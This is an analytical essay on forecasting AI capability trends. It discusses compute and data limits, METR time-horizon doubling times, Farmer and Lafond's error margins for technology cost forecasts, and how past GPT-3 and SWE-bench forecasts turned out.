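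- Data. Longterm Wiki attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the largest training run Epoch AI lists, or two and a half years of fivefold growth.
- Algorithmic efficiency. Better methods reach the same result with less compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) cites an estimate of threefold improvement a year, with substantial uncertainty. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrive at 3.5-fold. After five years, even these two estimates differ by more than a factor of two (243 against 525).

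Efficiency is particularly hard to measure because it depends on what counts as the same result. Asterisk gave the example of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that performed similarly to GPT-3 but was less flexible. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters. Comparing the two on simple requests would show a huge gain in efficiency, while testing them on a wide range of tasks would show a smaller one. Forecasters also risk counting the gain twice. They have to add later improvements in method to a controlled curve, which leaves them out, but not to a trend in released models' scores over time, which already includes them.

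The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep quadrupling every year, world spending on AI would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would add chips every year.

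Forecasts based on a single bottleneck can also be much too pessimistic. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Asterisk noted that processors had become 90,000 times faster in twenty years, while the speed of moving data between memory and processor had risen only 30-fold. If memory were the limit, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, which Asterisk likened to getting GPT-5 in 2040. It presented this as one scenario among several and listed ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch less data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model's name doesn't measure its compute, but frontier training compute grew far more than threefold.

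### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, objects to charts that put compute or cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis. His main example is OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model that can use more compute on a question to get a better answer. Its score on a mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line, but because the compute axis was logarithmic, each equal gain required several times as much compute as the last. A logarithmic vertical axis, as on Moore's chart, makes exponential growth look steady, but Ord argues that a logarithmic horizontal axis makes disappointing returns look like healthy progress.

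He shows that a crude method can produce the same nearly straight line, so the line is little evidence of a clever method. Researchers had run older models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer, and the models' scores also rose in nearly straight lines on such a chart.

The axis can also hide how far apart two products are in cost. When OpenAI announced o3, the model scored much higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles than its predecessor, o1. But the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as the cheapest version of o1, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Nobody had published results for both models at the same cost, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from a better model. Ord would want to see a steeper line or a higher ceiling before calling the gain substantial progress.

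One reply is that Moore's law also required exponentially growing inputs, which don't appear on charts that plot progress against time. If Wright's law explains why transistors became cheaper, each halving of the cost required cumulative production to grow by a large constant factor, and the cost fell exponentially over time only because demand for chips grew exponentially. Moore's law is widely considered a success, so needing exponentially growing inputs is not in itself a bad sign.

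I think the reply is right about the axis but doesn't fully answer Ord, because Wright's law is a power law and the returns on his charts are logarithmic. Suppose compute grows exponentially, as C = C₀ × e^(gt):

- With a power law, y = k × C^b, the result is y = k × C₀^b × e^(bgt), which grows exponentially.
- With logarithmic returns, y = a + b × log C, the result is y = a + b × log C₀ + bgt, which adds the same amount every year.

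Whether the same progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially over much the same models. Neither shape proves that the gains are worth their cost. That depends on whether customers will pay enough for each improvement to fund the next.

### How belief and spending shape the curve

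Chip makers invested partly because they expected density to keep doubling. Lafond and colleagues cite a similar explanation for Wright's law, in which experience leads a company to expect more production in future, which makes research into cheaper methods worth funding. A scaling curve can attract money in the same way. Investors who believe it pay for a larger model, and if that model performs as the curve predicted, they have more reason to pay for the next one. Revenue strengthens the effect. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it secure more compute.

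A loss of confidence would slow progress over time by reducing the compute available for the next model, but it would not change the scaling law, which relates a model's performance to its compute.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute as well. If training and experiments grow together, the model gives

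growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency relative to that of experimental compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so half the growth rate means twice the doubling time. If compute took twice as long to double, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become fourteen months.

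They then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend, because more of the growth needed to reach it would fall in the slow period.

Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave the model some support. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a fit with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. However, most of those horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

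METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has nearly doubled fits the model less well. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI helping researchers. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research. Their delays are therefore better read as conditional on compute remaining the bottleneck.

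### How the start date changes a time trend

A forecaster can extend a trend over time instead of forecasting each input, but then has to decide where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, each based on models from a different start date onward. The table uses these doubling times to estimate when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

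| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 747 days | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 498 days | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 338 days | January 2027 |

METR's interval for the middle estimate is 107 to 161 days, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. A forecaster who quotes only that interval leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use.

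These rates also predate METR's March 2026 correction, while the 12-hour starting point includes it. According to METR, the mistake had raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it made growth look slightly too fast. If the correction lowered the horizon at the end of a two-year trend by 20% and left the start unchanged, an 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days, a much smaller difference than the choice of window makes.

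The best reason to prefer the recent window is that developers have changed how they train models. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI's index has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had already found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The long window also depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest on its newer tasks.

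The recent window contains much less data. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which the original test had just 14 tasks. METR's newer test has more long tasks, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others take. METR (2026) acknowledges that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration.

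The choice of tasks also changed the recent rate. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old test and 89 days with the new one. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Both changes made the line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed.

Some of the recent growth may also be impossible to repeat. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it very quickly without increasing the total much. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The shorter doubling time would then reflect a temporary rise in reinforcement learning's share, and extending it for several years would give dates that are too early.

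I would use the 2023 window as the central estimate and show the other two beside it. The work-week horizon that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra gives this some support. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 40 in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and a single rounded figure isn't conclusive.

The forecast date depends on the starting level as well as the growth rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and got a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. The first row of the table uses almost the same growth rate but gives early 2028, because it starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the old trend line. This assumes that later models will stay as far above the line. If the lead is temporary or a measurement error, the forecast should start from the fitted line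 instead.

All three windows assume a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the growth could still change. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a working month modestly sooner, after about 432 days instead of 498. But the doubling times would add up to 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month after about 570 days and would never become infinite.

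METR notes that there is little data on how the doubling time will change. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, varying only the assumption about that change moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

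## Error margins and the record of past forecasts

The interval reported with a fitted doubling time mostly measures how well the line fits past data, not how far the future may stray from it. A better way to set the margin is to measure how far similar forecasts missed. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, using hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only and then scored against what happened next. Two published sets of language-model forecasts are now old enough to score as well.

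### Cost as a random walk

Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

log cost = a + μ × year + deviation

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost. Each year's deviation is separate from the others, so a bad year has no effect on the next one. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

log cost = last year's log cost + μ + shock

In this model a shock stays in every later cost, because each year starts from where the last one ended.

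Suppose a component costs $100 and normally gets 10% cheaper every year, but a shortage makes next year's cost $108 instead of $90. The straight-line forecast for the year after that is $81, while the random-walk forecast takes 10% off $108 to get about $97. The straight line is right if the shortage ends with no lasting effect, and the random walk is right if a factory has closed for good. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

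The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The costs in between cancel out of the average and affect only K, the typical size of a shock.

### The error formula

A forecast for t years ahead can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks will arrive. Each has a variance of K², and t independent shocks add up to K² × t.
- The estimated drift is itself uncertain. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by t, which multiplies its variance by t², giving K² × t²/m.

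Together they give

variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Forecast error comes from uncertainty about the trend and from new shocks. The two contribute equally when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend matters more.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report a drift of −0.50, which is a 39% fall in cost every year, and a K of 0.24, so a typical year's change differs from the average by a factor of about 1.27. They had 37 yearly changes. The central forecast for ten years is a fall of e⁵, or 148-fold. The margin of error takes three steps:

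1. t + t²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7.
2. The square root of 12.7 is 3.56, and multiplying by 0.24 gives a standard error of 0.86 in log cost.
3. A 95% range needs 2.03 standard errors either way, which is 1.73. Since e^1.73 is 5.7, the true cost could be 5.7 times higher or lower than forecast.

The cost would therefore fall by somewhere between 26-fold and about 840-fold. If the record had only five yearly changes with the same drift and noise, the factor would be about 38, and the range would run from 4-fold to about 5,700-fold. (The multiplier in the last step rises to 2.78, because five changes also give a poor estimate of K. It comes from the Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.)

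| Years ahead | Central fall in cost | Factor either way, 5 changes | 10 changes | 37 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.7-fold | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 8.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 38 | 11 | 5.7 |

A forecaster who knew the drift and K exactly would still have a ten-year factor of 4.4, so more history could not have narrowed the factor of 5.7 by much. With five changes, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself.

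At this rate of progress, an error by a factor of 5.7 means a forecast is only three and a half years early or late. Moore's 1975 projection of chip complexity was off by about the same factor after just five years.

The straight-line model gives far narrower margins. With 38 yearly costs scattered around the line by 0.24, its 95% range ten years out would be a factor of only 1.7. If shocks accumulate, a forecaster who relies on that range will be badly overconfident.

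### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household appliances and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they used six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast the cost in every later year on record. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

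Those 6,391 hindcasts are far from independent, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data. Long series also supply far more of them than short ones. By the paper's counting formula, the 79-year American milk series supplies about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. They also made the same forecasts on many simulated datasets of the same shape to see how much scatter to expect by chance.

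The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted size. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors for forecasts of almost every length up to 20 years. With that value, the ten-year factor for transistors rises from 5.7 to about 10.

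"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" sets the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63 because that value matched the observed forecast errors, so the agreement is partly built in. Estimating θ directly from each technology's own history gave a weighted average of only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Most of the series are too short to show which value is right. The wider error margin, which comes from θ = 0.63, is safer to use because it reflects how far off the forecasts actually were.

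Forecasts of up to 11 years showed little sign of bias. Over longer periods, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few data series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and prices had been falling about 10% a year. Their central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, a possibility that a straight line on a logarithmic chart would not show.

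### The 13 technologies they dropped

Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that did not improve, which affects what the record can show. These include crude oil, petrol, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over the period in their data.

The test for improvement used each technology's whole history, including the years that the hindcasts treat as unknown, so a forecaster at the time could not have run it. Someone picking at random from the 66 technologies would have had about a one in five chance of picking one with no significant improvement. The real risk is probably higher, because most of the data come from published studies of falling costs, and people rarely write such a study about a product whose cost did not fall.

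It is hard to say how much leaving out the 13 technologies makes the error margins look more reliable than they are. The 13 might have fitted the formula about as well as the rest, because the random walk can handle a technology with no trend, whose drift would be near zero, and the formula scales the margin to each technology's own noise. But some of them may have improved for several years and then stopped, and forecasters most need to know about those cases. Farmer and Lafond report no hindcast that includes the 13. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53, but every technology in those halves had already passed the test.

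Hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past data, show how far a forecast is likely to miss if the technology improves over the long run, but not how likely it is to improve. Expert judgement is not obviously better at predicting whether a technology will improve. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### What carries over to language models

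Records for language models are short. METR's window from 2023 covers about three yearly changes, and the formula for the expected squared error is valid only with more than three.

Dividing five years of data into 20 quarterly changes doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the drift, because the estimate still depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. It does improve the estimate of K, which in the transistor example would reduce the ten-year factor from 38 to about 16 if quarterly shocks were independent. Similarly, adding more models to the same few years can reduce measurement error, but it can't show how the trend behaves over a longer period.

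In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the average error fell steadily as the window of past data lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16, even though several of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. This is a reason to keep METR's slower rate, measured from 2019 onward, within the range of a forecast. It isn't decisive, because the arrival of reasoning models is a specific reason to expect a lasting change.

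The comparison with costs fails in several ways:

- **Measurement.** The random walk treats the latest value as exact. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An error in measuring one model does not carry over to the next, so the straight-line model describes this part of the uncertainty better. The cost data favour starting a forecast from the last point, but that is much less safe when the last point is so uncertain.
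- **Speed.** DNA sequencing was the fastest technology in the sample, with its cost halving about every ten months. METR's middle estimate has time horizons doubling every 131 days. Faster technologies also had noisier progress, so a margin borrowed from a slower one would probably be too narrow.
- **Frontiers.** A cost can go up as well as down, but the best score so far can never fall. Shocks to a frontier are therefore lopsided, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, while the formula assumes that they are symmetrical.
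- **Inputs.** Training compute is unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year, and a forecaster who expects a slowdown should not centre the forecast on the old drift.

For these reasons, the formula is better for checking overconfidence than for calculating exact intervals. If someone extends three years of data by five years and reports a margin of only a few months, the record of past forecasts for ordinary technologies gives good reason to doubt that margin.

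### When the forecaster knows future production

If spending and compute drive progress, we might expect a forecast that uses them to beat one that uses only the date. Lafond and colleagues tested the equivalent for costs by applying the same kind of hindcast to Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production. They assumed that the forecaster knew all future production, which gave Wright's law a large advantage.

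It did only slightly better than the plain time trend. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Cumulative production grows smoothly because a bad year barely changes the total, so it adds little to a forecast that already uses the date. For aluminium, yearly growth in production typically varied by about 26 percentage points around its average, while growth in the cumulative total varied by only 4.

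Their error formula also shows when production data would help more. In the random-walk formula, t²/m is the part that comes from not knowing the trend. For Wright's law, this part is multiplied by roughly

(future growth)² ÷ (past growth² + variance of past growth)

If cumulative production has grown steadily and its growth rate then halves, the part of the forecast variance that comes from error in the exponent falls to a quarter, because that error is multiplied by a smaller growth rate. The exponent is easier to estimate if past growth varied a lot.

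Pimpale and colleagues found something similar for language models. They hindcast the best scores on six benchmarks using either training compute or release date, and the date did better in most versions. When they first predicted a model's general capability and then its score, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points using the date and 10.5 using compute. When they predicted scores directly, compute did slightly better, with an error of 11.9 points compared with 12.5 for the date. They suggest that the date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

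A forecaster also has to predict inputs such as production, which may be harder than predicting costs. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They still extrapolated solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year, which put it at 20% of the world's energy use by 2027, but said they had no good error estimate for this.

### Extending GPT-3's benchmark scores

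Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, asked how much further scaling would be needed before models like GPT-3 got nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks of the day. His method had four steps:

1. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0% and the best possible result as 100%. Where a human score was available, he assumed that the best possible result was about 5% above it.
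2. He plotted the eight GPT-3 models' scores against the logarithm of their loss. He did not use model size because all eight had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than the small ones needed.
3. He extended the results with straight lines and with S-shaped curves.
4. He used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to convert loss into compute, and then into money.

Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least about a thousand times more compute, which would have cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more compute would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware could lower that cost to $1 billion to $10 billion over the following five to ten years. He expected the S-shaped curves to be too pessimistic, if anything.

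The conversion to compute was already uncertain because Kaplan and colleagues had published two slightly different sets of constants, and switching between them changed the estimates by a factor of two to five.

The first test came from Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden compared PaLM's performance with the S-shaped curves fitted to GPT-3 alone. PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the curve. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, on it for common sense and reading comprehension, and below it on general questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to.

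He was cautious about this result. The average depended on weighting each category equally, which was arbitrary. Google also had two more years of research to draw on and claimed to have improved its methods, so its model arguably should have beaten the old curve rather than just matched it.

In May 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was a weak test because Google had not published its size. It fell slightly above or slightly below the trend, depending on how he converted the figures in a press leak. For GPT-4 he used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions, on it for everyday common sense, and below it on interpreting pronouns and on reading questions that involve arithmetic. The average was again on the trend.

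| Model tested | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Average score | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | about 8 times | on the curve | arbitrary weighting of categories |
| PaLM 2 | about 24 times, from a leak | slightly above or below | uncertain compute |
| GPT-4 | about 65 times, estimated | on the curve | only four benchmarks |

OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks, and those 4 were already almost solved. A score near the top of a benchmark can hardly be far from an S-shaped curve, because the curve is nearly flat there. Still, the forecast was better than a guess. Finnveden drew the curves when many people thought GPT-3 might be close to the limit, and the average showed no sign of a sudden stop or jump over the next 65-fold increase.

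The conversion from loss to compute was the part that went wrong. Between the two checks, Finnveden replaced Kaplan's formulas with Hoffmann's, which use compute more efficiently. This change made the predicted progress faster even before he added any new models. One reader overlaid the published charts and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now do what had previously required 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that the two papers' losses were not comparable and that the reader had left out an adjustment Finnveden had already made.

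The same correction moved another forecast to a later date. Cotra had estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by starting from a model about as large as the brain. Hoffmann's results mean that a model of a given size needs much more training text, and when Finnveden updated a copy of Cotra's calculation to reflect this, the median compute estimate rose by a factor of about 300. A forecaster who had started from benchmark scores would instead have moved their date earlier after reading the same paper.

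### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025. They used a straight line to predict the best models' Elo ratings from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. In hindcasts, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the team had little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

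"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026, models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, and that the best public results, which relied on software developers had tuned around the model, would reach 87%.

The forecast was about 6 points higher than the best public result, or three months early. *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of developer-reported scores from There's AI For That, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025 and nothing higher until Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. Such tables do not fully agree, however. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 85% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model missing from the top of the other table.

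The team also predicted that the best public result would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob's table for April lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so the central date was off by at most about a month. The interval, almost two years wide, was too cautious in this case, but a single result can't show whether such intervals are generally too wide.

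The forecast for the simple scaffold was much too low. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with only a command line and a basic loop, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). gu-log is a blog written by an AI model, but its figure is close to those in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which lists the same model at 77.8%, 78.2% and 79% in three different scaffolds.

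| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best public result, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (February) |
| Best public result reaches 90% | March 2026 | by April 2026 |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

The largest miss is in the last row, where the forecast date was at least 16 months too late. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026 in Mini-SWE-agent, a plain scaffold that Vals AI used for every leading model.

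The simple scaffolds differed. Pimpale and colleagues allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per problem. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens on average, so the token limit would usually not have mattered, but the message limit might have. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the 23-point error.

They also made forecasts for two other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% for the best public results in January 2026. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, they predicted 0.73, where 1 is the expert level. They expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any outcome would fall inside that interval, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence for the method. The forecasts for all three benchmarks also depend on the same line from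 release dates to ratings, so they are not three independent tests.

### Curve, inputs or measure

A forecaster can often find out why a forecast was wrong by putting the actual inputs into the original curve. If the corrected forecast matches the result, the inputs were the problem. If it is still wrong, either the curve changed or the later result measures something different.

One of the SWE-bench forecasts was too high and the other was too low, although both used the same predicted ratings. If models had improved faster or slower than predicted, both forecasts should have been wrong in the same direction, so an error in the ratings cannot explain both misses.

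At least one of the curves from rating to score must therefore have changed, unless the difference in scaffolds is the cause. The simple-scaffold curve is more likely to have changed. Pimpale and colleagues expected tuned software to add 33 points in January 2026, but the gap between the best public result and the plain scaffold was only about 4 points. Newer models seem to do much of what the tuned software used to do for them. The team had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all their data came from models that predated reasoning training.

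The gap in scores between scaffolds had not closed for every model. Wizwand lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, at 76% with one scaffold and 68.4% with another.

The ratings may also have been wrong, but this is difficult to check because an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool has changed since 2025. To check them, the forecaster would have to rate the new models against the old ones.

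Some of the smaller forecast error may come from measurement, because scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Someone checking a forecast for early 2026 against these results could have reached different conclusions in January and March, even for the same models.

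Scores above 90% are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's audit found that about 16% of the questions had tests that reject correct solutions. A model can pass such a test if it happens to write the version the test expects, or if it saw the answer during training. The forecast that the best result would pass 90% in spring 2026 was correct about the score, but some of the last few points may have come from familiarity with the benchmark rather than better programming.
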